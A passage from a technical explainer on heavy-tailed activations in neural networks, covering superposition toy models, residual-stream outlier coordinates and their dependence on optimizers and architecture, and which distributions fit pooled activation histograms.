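When rare features fire independently, the variance of K, the number of active features, is close to its mean, so the excess kurtosis is 3 divided by that mean, as found earlier. If the 3,000 features fire in fixed groups of ten instead, the mean of K is still 30 but its variance is ten times larger, and the excess rises from 0.1 to 1. If some kinds of text activate many more features than others, so that the standard deviation of K is half its mean, the excess is 0.75 however many features there are.

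Text has correlations of this kind, and a model may arrange its features to reflect them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so interference from "December" helped them reconstruct "Christmas". Along the "Christmas" direction, related words tend to contribute on the same passages and reinforce each other. The distribution along that direction can then remain heavy-tailed after the features are added together, although the tail reflects a topic rather than a single word.

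The central limit theorem also requires finite variance. If amplitudes follow a power law with infinite variance, the largest term can be comparable in size to the whole sum, and the sum never becomes Gaussian. If the variance is finite but the fourth moment is infinite, the sum approaches a Gaussian, but its kurtosis is infinite for any finite number of terms, and estimates of the kurtosis tend to grow with sample size. Exponential amplitudes, like those of the curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, have finite moments of every order, so they cause neither problem.

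### Why a model would mix its features

Interference makes features harder to read, so a model is unlikely to learn it without some offsetting benefit. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) found such a benefit in a toy model they could solve exactly, and the benefit depends directly on kurtosis.

The model receives N independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and has to compute a weighted sum of their squares,

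y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + v_N x_N²,

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has only D dimensions, fewer than N. It assigns each feature a vector Wᵢ in this smaller space, adds the vectors up in proportion to the features' values, squares each coordinate of the result and sums the squares, plus a constant. With the best choice of constant, the average squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

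where k is the kurtosis of the features and the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The term with k − 1 is the loss from representing features at the wrong strength, which includes dropping them altogether. The other term is the loss from overlap. If two features overlap, the model's output contains their product xᵢxⱼ, which should not be there. Kurtosis affects only the first term, because xᵢ² has a variance of k − 1, whereas xᵢxⱼ has a variance of 1 whatever the kurtosis. Heavy tails therefore increase the loss from neglecting a feature without increasing the loss from overlap.

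The smallest case is easy to solve by hand. Suppose that two features of importance 1 compete for a single dimension. If the model represents one perfectly and drops the other, its loss is k − 1. If it gives both a squared length of n, its loss is

2(k − 1)(n − 1)² + 4n²,

which is lowest at n = (k − 1)/(k + 1), where it equals 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). This is below k − 1 exactly when k is greater than 3. At a kurtosis of 30, sharing the dimension reduces the loss from 29 to about 3.7.

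Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold applies to any number of features. They define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

with the sum running over all features, including i itself. It can be read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. It is 1 if the feature's vector is perpendicular to all the others, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most D. Once the model has chosen the best lengths for its vectors, a little more capacity for feature i reduces the loss at a rate of

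2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If k is above 3, this rate falls as Cᵢ grows, so the model does better by spreading capacity over several features. If k is below 3, the rate rises, so the model gives each of the D most important features a whole dimension and drops the rest. If k is exactly 3, the rate is constant. Independent Gaussian features of equal variance have no preferred directions, so if they are also equally important, sharing a dimension neither helps nor hurts.

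Their main worked example has six features in three dimensions. Five have importance 1, and the remaining one has importance V. It earns a dimension of its own when

V ≥ 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4),

and the model drops it when V ≤ 10/(3k + 1). Between these limits it shares dimensions with the others. The table also gives the firing rate that corresponds to each kurtosis, assuming amplitudes spread uniformly over positive and negative values, for which the kurtosis is 1.8/p.

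| Kurtosis | Firing rate | Dropped below V = | Own dimension above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 45% | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 6% | 0.11 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 2.48 |

At a kurtosis of 4, a feature that is 25% more important than the others gets its own dimension and avoids interference, but at a kurtosis of 30 it must be more than twice as important. This threshold never exceeds 2.5 times the importance of the others, so a sufficiently important feature always gets its own dimension. The threshold below which the model drops a feature approaches zero as kurtosis increases, so the main effect of very heavy tails is that the model keeps features it would otherwise drop.

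Sparsity matters in this model only because it raises kurtosis. A feature with a Laplace distribution is active on every input, but its kurtosis of 6 would also favour sharing.

### How superposition hides the tails that favour it

Scherlis and colleagues show in an appendix that a feature's capacity is also the squared correlation between the feature and the activation along the feature's own direction. For independent features of equal variance, this is the feature's share of the variance along that direction. The formula for the excess kurtosis of a sum then implies that the feature contributes Cᵢ²κᵢ to the excess kurtosis along that direction.

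Since the capacities add up to at most D, their average is at most D/N. For 3,000 features in 300 dimensions, that is 10%, and an excess kurtosis of 297 shrinks to about 3 even along the direction of a typical feature. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average is 1%. If each of these features is active on one token in a thousand, it has an excess kurtosis of about 3,000 by itself but contributes only 0.3 along its own direction. Most coordinates presumably don't line up with any feature, and excess kurtosis is even lower along such directions.

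Heavy tails thus favour superposition, which in turn makes them harder to detect in the activations. For features with Gaussian amplitudes, the contribution along a feature's own direction is roughly (3/p) × (D/N)². Making every feature ten times rarer raises this contribution tenfold if the number of features stays the same, but lowers it tenfold if the model uses the reduced interference to store ten times as many features.

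*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) estimates how densely features could be packed, calculating that an optimal code needs about p dimensions per feature. This fits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues well, except in some ranges of sparsity where those networks stayed in less efficient arrangements. At that density D/N equals p, and a feature contributes only 3p to the excess kurtosis along its own direction. In this extreme case, sparser features would make a model's activations look more Gaussian. It is unknown whether language models pack their features nearly this densely.

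Even when adding sparse features together produces nearly Gaussian activations, a nonlinear layer can turn them back into sparse, heavy-tailed outputs. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) generated 512 features, each active on one input in 64, and compressed them into 64 dimensions with a random matrix. Each feature had a kurtosis of about 113. If the entries of the matrix were Gaussian, a typical coordinate of the compressed input would have had a kurtosis of about 3.6. They trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features. In one of these networks, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature. These neurons had moderately negative biases, which presumably suppressed interference from other features.

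### How far the toy model holds

The exact threshold depends on the quadratic model, but the general pattern depends less on the choice of model. Scherlis and colleagues repeated the experiment numerically, replacing squaring with ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU). They also tested the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, which has to reconstruct each feature separately. In all cases, features jumped from being dropped to having their own dimension when sparsity was mild, but passed through a region of sharing when it was strong. However, with six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder made features share even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which never happened in the quadratic model.

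In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the threshold for independent, centred features and this loss, but caution against applying it to other models. They also note that it describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. For example, Jermyn and colleagues trained networks at different learning rates and found that they reached the same loss with very different numbers of neurons dedicated to a single feature, so the loss alone did not determine how much the neurons mixed features.

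A series of experiments in the survey gives a clearer counterexample. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the others. This looked like evidence that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the training target, and it disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task with squared error, and the network handled half the features and ignored the rest, even though all of them were sparse. Sharing appeared when they raised the error to a higher power, which penalizes large errors on neglected features more heavily. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron was used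 by ten to twelve features. Sparse inputs were therefore not enough to produce sharing, which depended on the loss function.

Features can also share dimensions for reasons unrelated to their tails. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons responded to several features even though the network had room to separate them. Random initial weights had put those features on the same neuron, and training left them there. Correlation between features is another reason. Prieto and colleagues compared their ReLU autoencoders with purely linear ones, whose best solution depends only on the features' covariance, not their kurtosis. When the bottleneck was tight, both kinds of network compressed twelve correlated features in the same way, using the correlations. With more dimensions, the ReLU network switched to putting pairs of features in opposite directions,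 the kind of arrangement Elhage and colleagues had found for sparse features. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, also pushed networks trained on the Wikipedia passages towards the correlation-based solution.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with language models. It examines the output matrices, which have one row per vocabulary token, of four families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. With tokens treated as features, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1 divided by the model's width, as the paper's toy model predicts for strong superposition. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on model size also fell approximately in inverse proportion to width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

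These results are consistent with superposition but are only weak evidence about its cause. Random vectors have the same average squared overlap, and a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens cannot fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, however the features are distributed. In Liu and colleagues' toy model, changing the weight decay alone moved a network between weak and strong superposition on the same data. Heavy tails may be one reason language models mix their features, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each proposed cause contributes to neurons that respond to several features in a trained model.

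## Heavy tails across the coordinates of the residual stream

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream often take much larger values than the rest. Tim Dettmers reported such outliers in large models, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This is surprising if the axes are arbitrary. In a residual stream with d coordinates, a feature that points in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its strength to a typical coordinate, which is under 3% when d is 1,280. Even a very strong feature should therefore be spread across all the coordinates instead of concentrated in a few.

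Elhage and colleagues designed their 2023 experiments to explain these outliers. They trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, and ran it on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 on any token. The number of outliers grew with depth, and a typical layer had between 20 and 60. This count doesn't distinguish coordinates that are large on every token from those that are large on only one of the 131,072.

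Kurtosis measures heavy tails without needing a threshold. Across the coordinates of each token's vector, it was far above 3, the value that randomly oriented features would give. Multiplying the same vectors by a fixed random rotation lowered it to almost exactly 3.

### What the rotation shows

The rotated result follows from geometry alone, whatever the features are. A random rotation turns a vector of length r into r times a random unit vector u. Because the squares of u's coordinates add up to 1, the kurtosis of the rotated coordinates (ignoring their mean, which is close to zero) is

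d × (u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + … + u_d⁴).

The average of each uᵢ⁴ over all rotations is 3/(d(d + 2)), so the expected kurtosis is 3d/(d + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates. A single vector's kurtosis typically differs from this by about 0.14. The result is the same whether the original vector has one nonzero entry, contains one active feature, or is a sum of thousands of features. The heavy tails therefore depend on the axes in which the model stores its activations, but the rotation provides no information about sparsity.

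The high kurtosis before the rotation shows that some axes are special, but a single coordinate is enough to produce it. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian and the remaining one is an outlier, the kurtosis is 3.8 when the outlier lies at 6 standard deviations, 9.3 at 10, 74 at 20 and about 1,000 at 100. The highest possible value is about 1,278.

This ceiling rises with the width of the model. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, analysed a vector of D coordinates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and one outlier of size D. Its kurtosis is

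D − 4 + 12/D − 6/D²,

so a wider model can have a higher kurtosis without having more outliers. They also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and measured the same kurtosis as Elhage and colleagues. For the first token of a text, the average over layers was 820 in a model with 1,024 coordinates and 1,657 in one with 2,048. Both are about 80% of the maximum, which implies that a single coordinate typically accounted for around 90% of the vector's squared length. On later tokens the averages were 162 and 352.

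Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input. These coordinates, like the one near 9 in the earlier table, need not be heavy-tailed across tokens. The extreme values on first tokens are rare, so they can make a coordinate heavy-tailed across tokens. If a coordinate were large on the first token of each 256-token sequence and constant elsewhere, its across-token kurtosis would be about 254. Such a coordinate would be sparse, but it would only mark the start of the text.

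### How a special basis can escape the test

The test can fail to detect a privileged basis when the features are Gaussian, and also when they are sparse but each coordinate mixes enough of them.

For example, suppose that each feature's direction has entries of equal size and random sign on a tenth of the coordinates, and zeros on the rest. The axes are special here, since a random direction would have hardly any zeros. A token with one active feature has an across-coordinate kurtosis of 10, or an excess of 7. If 100 features of equal strength are active, the formula for sums divides this excess by 100, so the kurtosis is 3.07. If the model had 100,000 features, each could still be inactive on 99.9% of tokens.

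A kurtosis above 3 is therefore good evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 is only weak evidence against one, even if the features are sparse. This difference matters more under superposition, because a model with many more features than coordinates has to put several features on each coordinate.

### Rotating the model during training

Elhage and colleagues tested two possible causes of the special axes. The first was layer normalization, which rescales the residual-stream vector before each module reads it. The standard version subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the choice of axes. They replaced it with

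xᵢ → α xᵢ / √(average of x₁², …, x_d²),

where one learned scale α applies to every coordinate. The modified model predicted text equally well, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

The other was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a very large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in coordinates of their own. To test this, they rotated the residual stream of the trained model and adjusted all its matrices to match. The loss, about 3.02 nats, changed by much less than it varied between models trained from different random starts, so the finished model's performance evidently did not depend on its original axes.

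Arithmetic could still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In the first, all the layers used the same rotation, so they shared one set of axes and the stream had another. In the second, every read from the stream and every write to it had a different rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes. Both models performed as well as the ordinary one, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

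Elhage and colleagues found that the model with a shared rotation still had heavy tails in the axes used by its layers, about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. The model with independent rotations had only small tails, mostly in early layers. This suggests that outliers build up when many layers work in the same axes, with each layer contributing a little.

These models all learned from the same kind of text and predicted it equally well, so they presumably needed similar features. Yet the kurtosis along rows ranged from about 3 to far higher, depending on how the layers were connected to the stream. The sparsity of the features therefore did not determine how heavy the tails were.

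### The role of the optimizer

The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Because each weight has its own v, the update depends on the axes. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 4). Adam divides each component by its own size, so both weights move by η. If the axes were turned so that the first lay along the gradient, the gradient would be (5, 0) and Adam would move only along that axis. In the original axes, this is a step of (0.6η, 0.8η). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which simply follows the gradient, takes the same step in either case.

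Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam after ruling out other causes, but did not claim to have proved it. Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers directly. They were interested in quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits and loses accuracy when a few outliers stretch the range the bits must cover. They also used a single learned scale in the normalization, as Elhage and colleagues had, and changed softmax, the function that makes the weights of each attention head add up to 1. Because of that constraint, the weights can't all be small even when no token is relevant, and much of the weight often goes to the first token. Their "softmax-1" adds 1 to the denominator, which allows all the weights to be close to zero.

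They also built an optimizer called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated axes, and rotates the update back. The table shows their results for GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Optimizer | Normalization scale | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Standard | 264 | 26.9 |
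| Adam | Single | Softmax-1 | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | Single | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Standard | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Softmax-1 | 188 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Softmax-1 | 381 | 26.7 |

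RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's update separately. With the architecture held fixed, both produced heavy tails, while SGD produced almost none. The model trained with plain SGD also predicted text much worse, which could explain its lack of outliers, but SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity of all. That comparison is not exact because SGD with momentum needed eight times as much training. OrthoAdam allows a closer comparison because it trains for the same time as Adam and reaches nearly the same perplexity. Its kurtosis is 3.0, compared with 140 for Adam.

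Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of outliers. Their results support a more limited conclusion, since kurtosis was low only in models with both architectural changes. Restoring either the standard softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate raised the kurtosis to between 188 and 381, even with OrthoAdam. They did not report a model trained with SGD on the unmodified architecture.

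The causes also interact in other models. In a 130-million-parameter model with the Llama 2 architecture, the kurtosis on tokens after the first was 170. It was 181 with softmax-1 alone and 170 with OrthoAdam alone, but 6.9 with both. In the GPT-2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone reduced it from 142 to 20, while softmax-1 alone did not reduce it. Someone who changed one factor at a time could therefore conclude that the optimizer is the main cause in GPT-2 and irrelevant in the Llama 2 architecture.

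### Training a larger model without outliers

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined several of these ideas in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ stretches the axes, and uses UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the axes rotates this update too, so Muon does not favour the stored coordinates.

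They also used a single normalization scale. Muon requires a lot of computation for the large matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so they kept Adam for these and added a learned matrix next to each to spread any outliers over many coordinates.

To separate the effects, they trained versions of the model on 100 billion tokens:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
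|---|---|
| Adam, standard architecture | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for every matrix, including embeddings | 361.35 |
| Muon plus only one of the two architectural changes | 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change |
| Muon plus both changes | 0.04 |

Changing the optimizer for the internal matrices alone had little effect. The excess fell by about four-fifths when Muon also trained the embeddings, and almost to zero only with both architectural changes. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that the optimizer's contribution in this work has to be separated from the architecture's. The table does not include Adam with both architectural changes, so how much the optimizer matters once they are in place remains open.

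Park and colleagues then trained the full version on a trillion tokens. Its kurtosis stayed low throughout, although the often-quoted figure of 0.04 comes from the shorter run. Before quantization, the model averaged 44.4% on ten benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for a model they trained with Adam on the same amount of text. Outliers are therefore not essential to a capable model of this size, though removing them may slightly reduce performance.

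The experiment also weakens the theory that attention causes outliers. In this theory, a head avoids passing on information by putting nearly all its weight on an unimportant token, which requires extreme activations. Heads in the outlier-free model still concentrated their attention on the first tokens, but they did so with values spread over many coordinates. No activation in the components that Park and colleagues examined was more than six standard deviations from the mean. This is compatible with the effect of softmax-1 in the smaller models, because attention could encourage outliers under one training method without requiring them under another.

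The evidence from fine-tuning is more mixed. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four benchmarks, but slightly higher kurtosis on a fifth, the easier version of the ARC science-question test. Fine-tuning starts from a model whose axes may already be special, so changing the optimizer at that stage is a weaker test of what created the outliers.

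### Normalization and shared directions

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute outliers to an interaction between architecture and optimizer, but emphasize normalization more. They found outliers with every kind of normalization layer they tried, including one without a learned scale. Removing the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable, greatly reduced the outliers. In models with 7 billion parameters, their measure of kurtosis averaged more than 600 with normalization and stayed below 10 without it.

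Their measure differs from that of Elhage and colleagues. For each coordinate j, they compute the root-mean-square value sⱼ over many tokens, and then

K = average of sⱼ⁴ / (average of sⱼ²)²,

where the averages run over coordinates. K is 1 when every coordinate has the same typical size, and d when one coordinate dominates completely. It depends only on differences in scale. If every coordinate held one sparse feature and all the features were equally strong on average, K would be 1, just as it would be for Gaussian coordinates of equal variance. A low K is therefore compatible with any degree of sparsity.

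They used this measure to compare optimizers on models with 125 million parameters. In the standard architecture, K was 61 with a high learning rate and fell to 5.1 when they replaced Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in learned, rotated axes. Without the normalization layers, the same replacement reduced K from 12 to 1.2. Prediction improved slightly in both cases. Lowering the learning rate also reduced outliers, and so did increasing ε, which weakens Adam's separate rescaling of each weight's update.

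He and colleagues connect the outliers to similarities between tokens. If the activations of n tokens are scaled so that their average square is 1, then

n²d K + Σ (cᵢ·cⱼ)² = Σ (x_a·x_b)².

Here cᵢ is the column of coordinate i's values across the tokens, and x_a is the vector of token a. The sum on the left runs over pairs of different coordinates, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. When the vectors of different tokens are nearly parallel, the right-hand side is large, so either K must be large or different coordinates must be strongly correlated. A rotation can lower K and strengthen the correlations, or do the reverse, without changing the total, so the identity alone does not explain why outliers appear. He and colleagues found that the link between parallel vectors and a high K depended on whether the optimizer treated coordinates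 separately.

In one layer of a model with 1.2 billion parameters, K rose above 1,000 during training while the average correlation between token vectors rose above 0.8. Vectors this similar share a large component that is present on nearly every token. If that component lies along a few axes, it can make every row heavy-tailed even though it is far from sparse across tokens.

He and colleagues suggest that outliers arise partly from the task itself, because the similarities between vectors reflect how a model organizes its inputs. Even without normalization layers, K rose slowly during training, to a maximum of around 20 in the 1.2-billion-parameter model. What the model learns may therefore contribute modestly to outliers, though not necessarily through sparsity.

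### Residual connections

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, propose that residual connections also cause heavy tails. With these connections, each layer adds its output to the old vector, so each coordinate keeps its previous value and much of its tail. Without them, each layer replaces the vector with a new one, and every new coordinate mixes many of the old ones. Under simplifying assumptions, this mixing divides the excess kurtosis by a number proportional to the width, much as adding many features together does.

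They tested this in models with 24 layers and 194 million parameters. With residual connections and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the excess kurtosis after training was 73,998 in layer 8, 40,527 in layer 16 and 553 in layer 22. With KL Shampoo, an optimizer that treats weight matrices as a whole, the excess kurtosis grew less but remained high. A model without residual connections, also trained with KL Shampoo, had an excess kurtosis of 0.259 in layer 16. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 43.5%, compared with 45.2% for the residual model with the same optimizer.

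The largest of these figures, near 74,000, cannot be the kurtosis of a single token's coordinates, because the kurtosis of 768 coordinates cannot exceed about 766. It is possible only for a distribution pooled over many tokens, and would arise if about one entry in 74,000, or one for every 96 tokens, held nearly all the variance. The extreme values must therefore be concentrated on a small share of tokens as well as on a few coordinates, like those that Kaul and colleagues found on first tokens. These figures are not comparable with those from the 2023 test, although both are called kurtosis.

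Ji and colleagues conclude that a better optimizer can reduce the tails of residual models but not eliminate them. The model of Park and colleagues is a counterexample, since it kept its residual connections and had almost no excess kurtosis. The theory itself suggests how to reconcile the two results. If a layer adds a Gaussian output with variance m to a coordinate with variance 1 and excess kurtosis γ, the new excess is approximately

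γ / (1 + m)².

This is smaller than γ, so in the idealized calculation the residual connection preserves existing tails without creating them. If m is 0.1, for example, the excess falls by 17%. Once training prevents outliers from forming, the connection has little to preserve. The residual models of Ji and colleagues also used ordinary RMSNorm, which has a separate scale for each coordinate. In Kaul and colleagues' experiments with OrthoAdam, using this form of RMSNorm was enough to bring back outliers.

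### Why removing the tails does not show that features are dense

The experiments differ on which cause matters most, but they all show that training choices can reduce the kurtosis from hundreds or thousands to about 3 with little effect on performance. Kaul and colleagues' largest models, with 1.4 billion parameters, had perplexities of 13.4 with outliers and 13.3 without. The heavy tails across coordinates therefore come largely from how the models are built and trained. They are poor evidence that features are sparse, since a few coordinates with a constant offset can produce them.

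Features in random directions give a kurtosis of about 3 however sparse they are, so the models without outliers are not evidence of dense features either. None of these experiments measured how often features fire, so the features of these models could be as sparse as those of ordinary models, or sparser.

The same applies to the nearly Gaussian histograms that Ji and colleagues obtained by removing residual connections. If features point in random directions, pooling the coordinates of many tokens gives the same mixture of Gaussians as projecting the vectors onto a random direction. The excess kurtosis would be 0.259 if the vectors' squared lengths had a standard deviation of about 29% of their mean, however sparse the features were.

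## Which distribution fits activations best

Another way to look for heavy tails is to plot every activation at one point in a model as a single histogram and see which standard curve it resembles. Conjecture, an AI safety company, did this for GPT-2 medium in *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), plotting the values in the residual stream near the start of the network and at layer 10. Its researchers described both histograms as nearly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. They had to some extent expected a near-Gaussian shape because of the central limit theorem.

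They also found it puzzling, because mixing strong enough to make activations Gaussian might seem to destroy the information in them. But a vector whose histogram looks Gaussian can still hold that information, because the histogram discards the position of each value. For example, the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues could recover sparse features from compressed inputs whose coordinates would have looked nearly Gaussian.

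### Gaussian, logistic or Student-t

In the comments on *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, Fabien Roger objected that some of the curves did not look Gaussian even without the outliers, and that exponential decays fitted them well. Roger took this as evidence against the idea that a language model is a collection of small independent heuristics, because the activations of such a model should be much more Gaussian than those plotted.

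Another commenter had found in unpublished work that the tails of activations usually decay at a rate between e^(−x²), as a Gaussian's do, and e^(−x), and are typically closer to e^(−x). The commenter therefore recommended the logistic distribution, which has exponential tails. Distributions also varied between directions, and those along directions learned by neurons trained for sparsity were often strongly skewed or two-peaked. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that many facts about language have such distributions and that copying them is efficient for a model. This is close to the argument from sparse features, but it concerns selected directions rather than the pooled histogram, and training for sparsity would favour such directions anyway.

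A further analysis in November 2024 used curve fitting instead of judgement by eye. It covered three GPT-2 models and three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the input text, with 200 sentences for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as a language or a tone. For every layer and combination, the analysis fitted a range of distributions to the residual-stream values. In Pythia, the logistic distribution or a close relative fitted best in 85% of cases. In GPT-2, a Student-t distribution with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases, and the logistic family fitted best in about two-thirds of the others.

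These two families imply very different extremes. The logistic distribution has a kurtosis of 4.2. A Student-t distribution has a kurtosis of

3 + 6/(ν − 4),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom, provided that ν is above 4. At 4 or below, the kurtosis is infinite. In the few Pythia cases where a Student-t distribution won, ν was between 2 and 3.7.

*Learning from Students* (2024), a paper on low-precision number formats, compared only the Gaussian and Student-t distributions. The Student-t fitted the activations better in both OPT-1B, where ν averaged about 5.9 over the layers (a kurtosis of about 6.1), and BLOOM-560M, where it averaged 6.75 (a kurtosis of about 5.2). The value of ν varied enough between layers that it probably fell below 4 in some. In the weights of the same models, ν averaged 6.7 and 5.9, so BLOOM's weights had, if anything, slightly heavier tails than its activations.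 Heavy tails can evidently have causes other than features that fire rarely, because the weights have them too and do not change from token to token.

### Why a pooled histogram cannot settle the matter

One such cause is pooling. Suppose that every value is Gaussian with mean zero, but that its variance V depends on the token or coordinate it comes from. Statisticians call the combined distribution a scale mixture of Gaussians. Its kurtosis is

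3 × E[V²] / (E[V])².

Dümbgen and Zerial's result gave the same formula for vectors of unequal length, but here V can vary for any reason. If half the tokens have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 4, the average of V is 2.5 and the average of V² is 8.5. The kurtosis is therefore 4.08, close to the logistic's 4.2, even though each token's values are Gaussian.

With a suitable distribution of V, a scale mixture can reproduce each of the fitted shapes exactly. An exponentially distributed variance gives a Laplace distribution. If 1/V follows a gamma distribution instead, the result is a Student-t. The logistic distribution is also a scale mixture of Gaussians. The amount of variation they require is modest:

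| Shape of the histogram | Kurtosis | Standard deviation of V, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 0% |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 63% |
| Laplace | 6 | 100% |
| Student-t, 6 degrees of freedom | 6 | 100% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 141% |

Commenters on the Conjecture post also raised this possibility. One had seen similar curves in unrelated data and had taken them first for Gaussians, then for Student-t distributions, before recognizing a mixture of many Gaussians, one for each natural class of object. Another objected that the plots did not look like a mixture of a few Gaussians. Someone replied that a Student-t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with equal means and different variances, and looks just like the plots.

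This explanation could apply to the fits to Pythia and GPT-2 because they pooled values from all coordinates, as *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, a follow-up by the same author, notes. Residual stream coordinates differ in scale, and tokens differ in vector length. Coordinates can also differ in average value. The fits left small extra peaks unexplained on both sides of the main one, and a coordinate that stays near a fixed value on every token would produce such a peak.

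The follow-up gives some evidence that the mixture varies with the text. It estimated the distribution of values for each combination of subject and attribute from 80% of the sentences, then tried to identify the subject and attribute of the remaining sentences from their values, ignoring positions in the vector. For many subjects it achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.1 for random guessing among ten subjects. Japanese was much easier to recognize, and Spanish and text in capitals were fairly easy. Different kinds of text therefore produce histograms of different shapes, and a histogram over a mixed corpus combines them.

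Keeping only the extreme values improved the average scores in four of the six models, by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes. In the two smaller Pythia models, it failed almost completely. Where it worked, the tails evidently carried information about the text, as expected if sparse features produced them. But a language or style applies to a whole sentence, so a feature for Japanese could be active on every token of a Japanese sentence. The tail would then reflect differences between documents rather than rare events within them.

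A sparse feature is an extreme scale mixture, so the two are not strict alternatives. If V is zero on most tokens and takes a constant positive value on a fraction p of them, the formula gives 3/p, the kurtosis of a sparse feature with a Gaussian amplitude. A histogram cannot distinguish a variance that is usually zero from one that is merely lower on some tokens, except near the centre, where interference blurs the difference.

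The size of the tails gives some evidence about whether features are independent. When independent features point in random directions, the excess kurtosis of the pooled values is a constant divided by the average number of active features per token. The constant is 3 for on/off features, 9 for Gaussian amplitudes with mean zero and 18 for exponential amplitudes. To match the logistic's excess kurtosis of 1.2, a model could have only 2.5, 7.5 or 15 active features per token, respectively. With 100 active features, the excess would be between 0.03 and 0.18. If a language model has dozens or hundreds of active features per token, sparsity alone would produce a histogram closer to Gaussian than the histograms that were fitted.

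Roger's inference therefore seems right about independence. Something other than many small, independent contributions must shape these histograms. It could be a few dominant coordinates, features that fire together, or differences in vector length. Only the first two could involve sparse features.

The same problem arises with photographs. Field took high kurtosis in the responses of model cells as a sign of a sparse code. But contrast varies across a scene, so responses that were Gaussian at any given contrast would still have a kurtosis above 3 over a set of photographs.

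### Inputs to a block and states inside it

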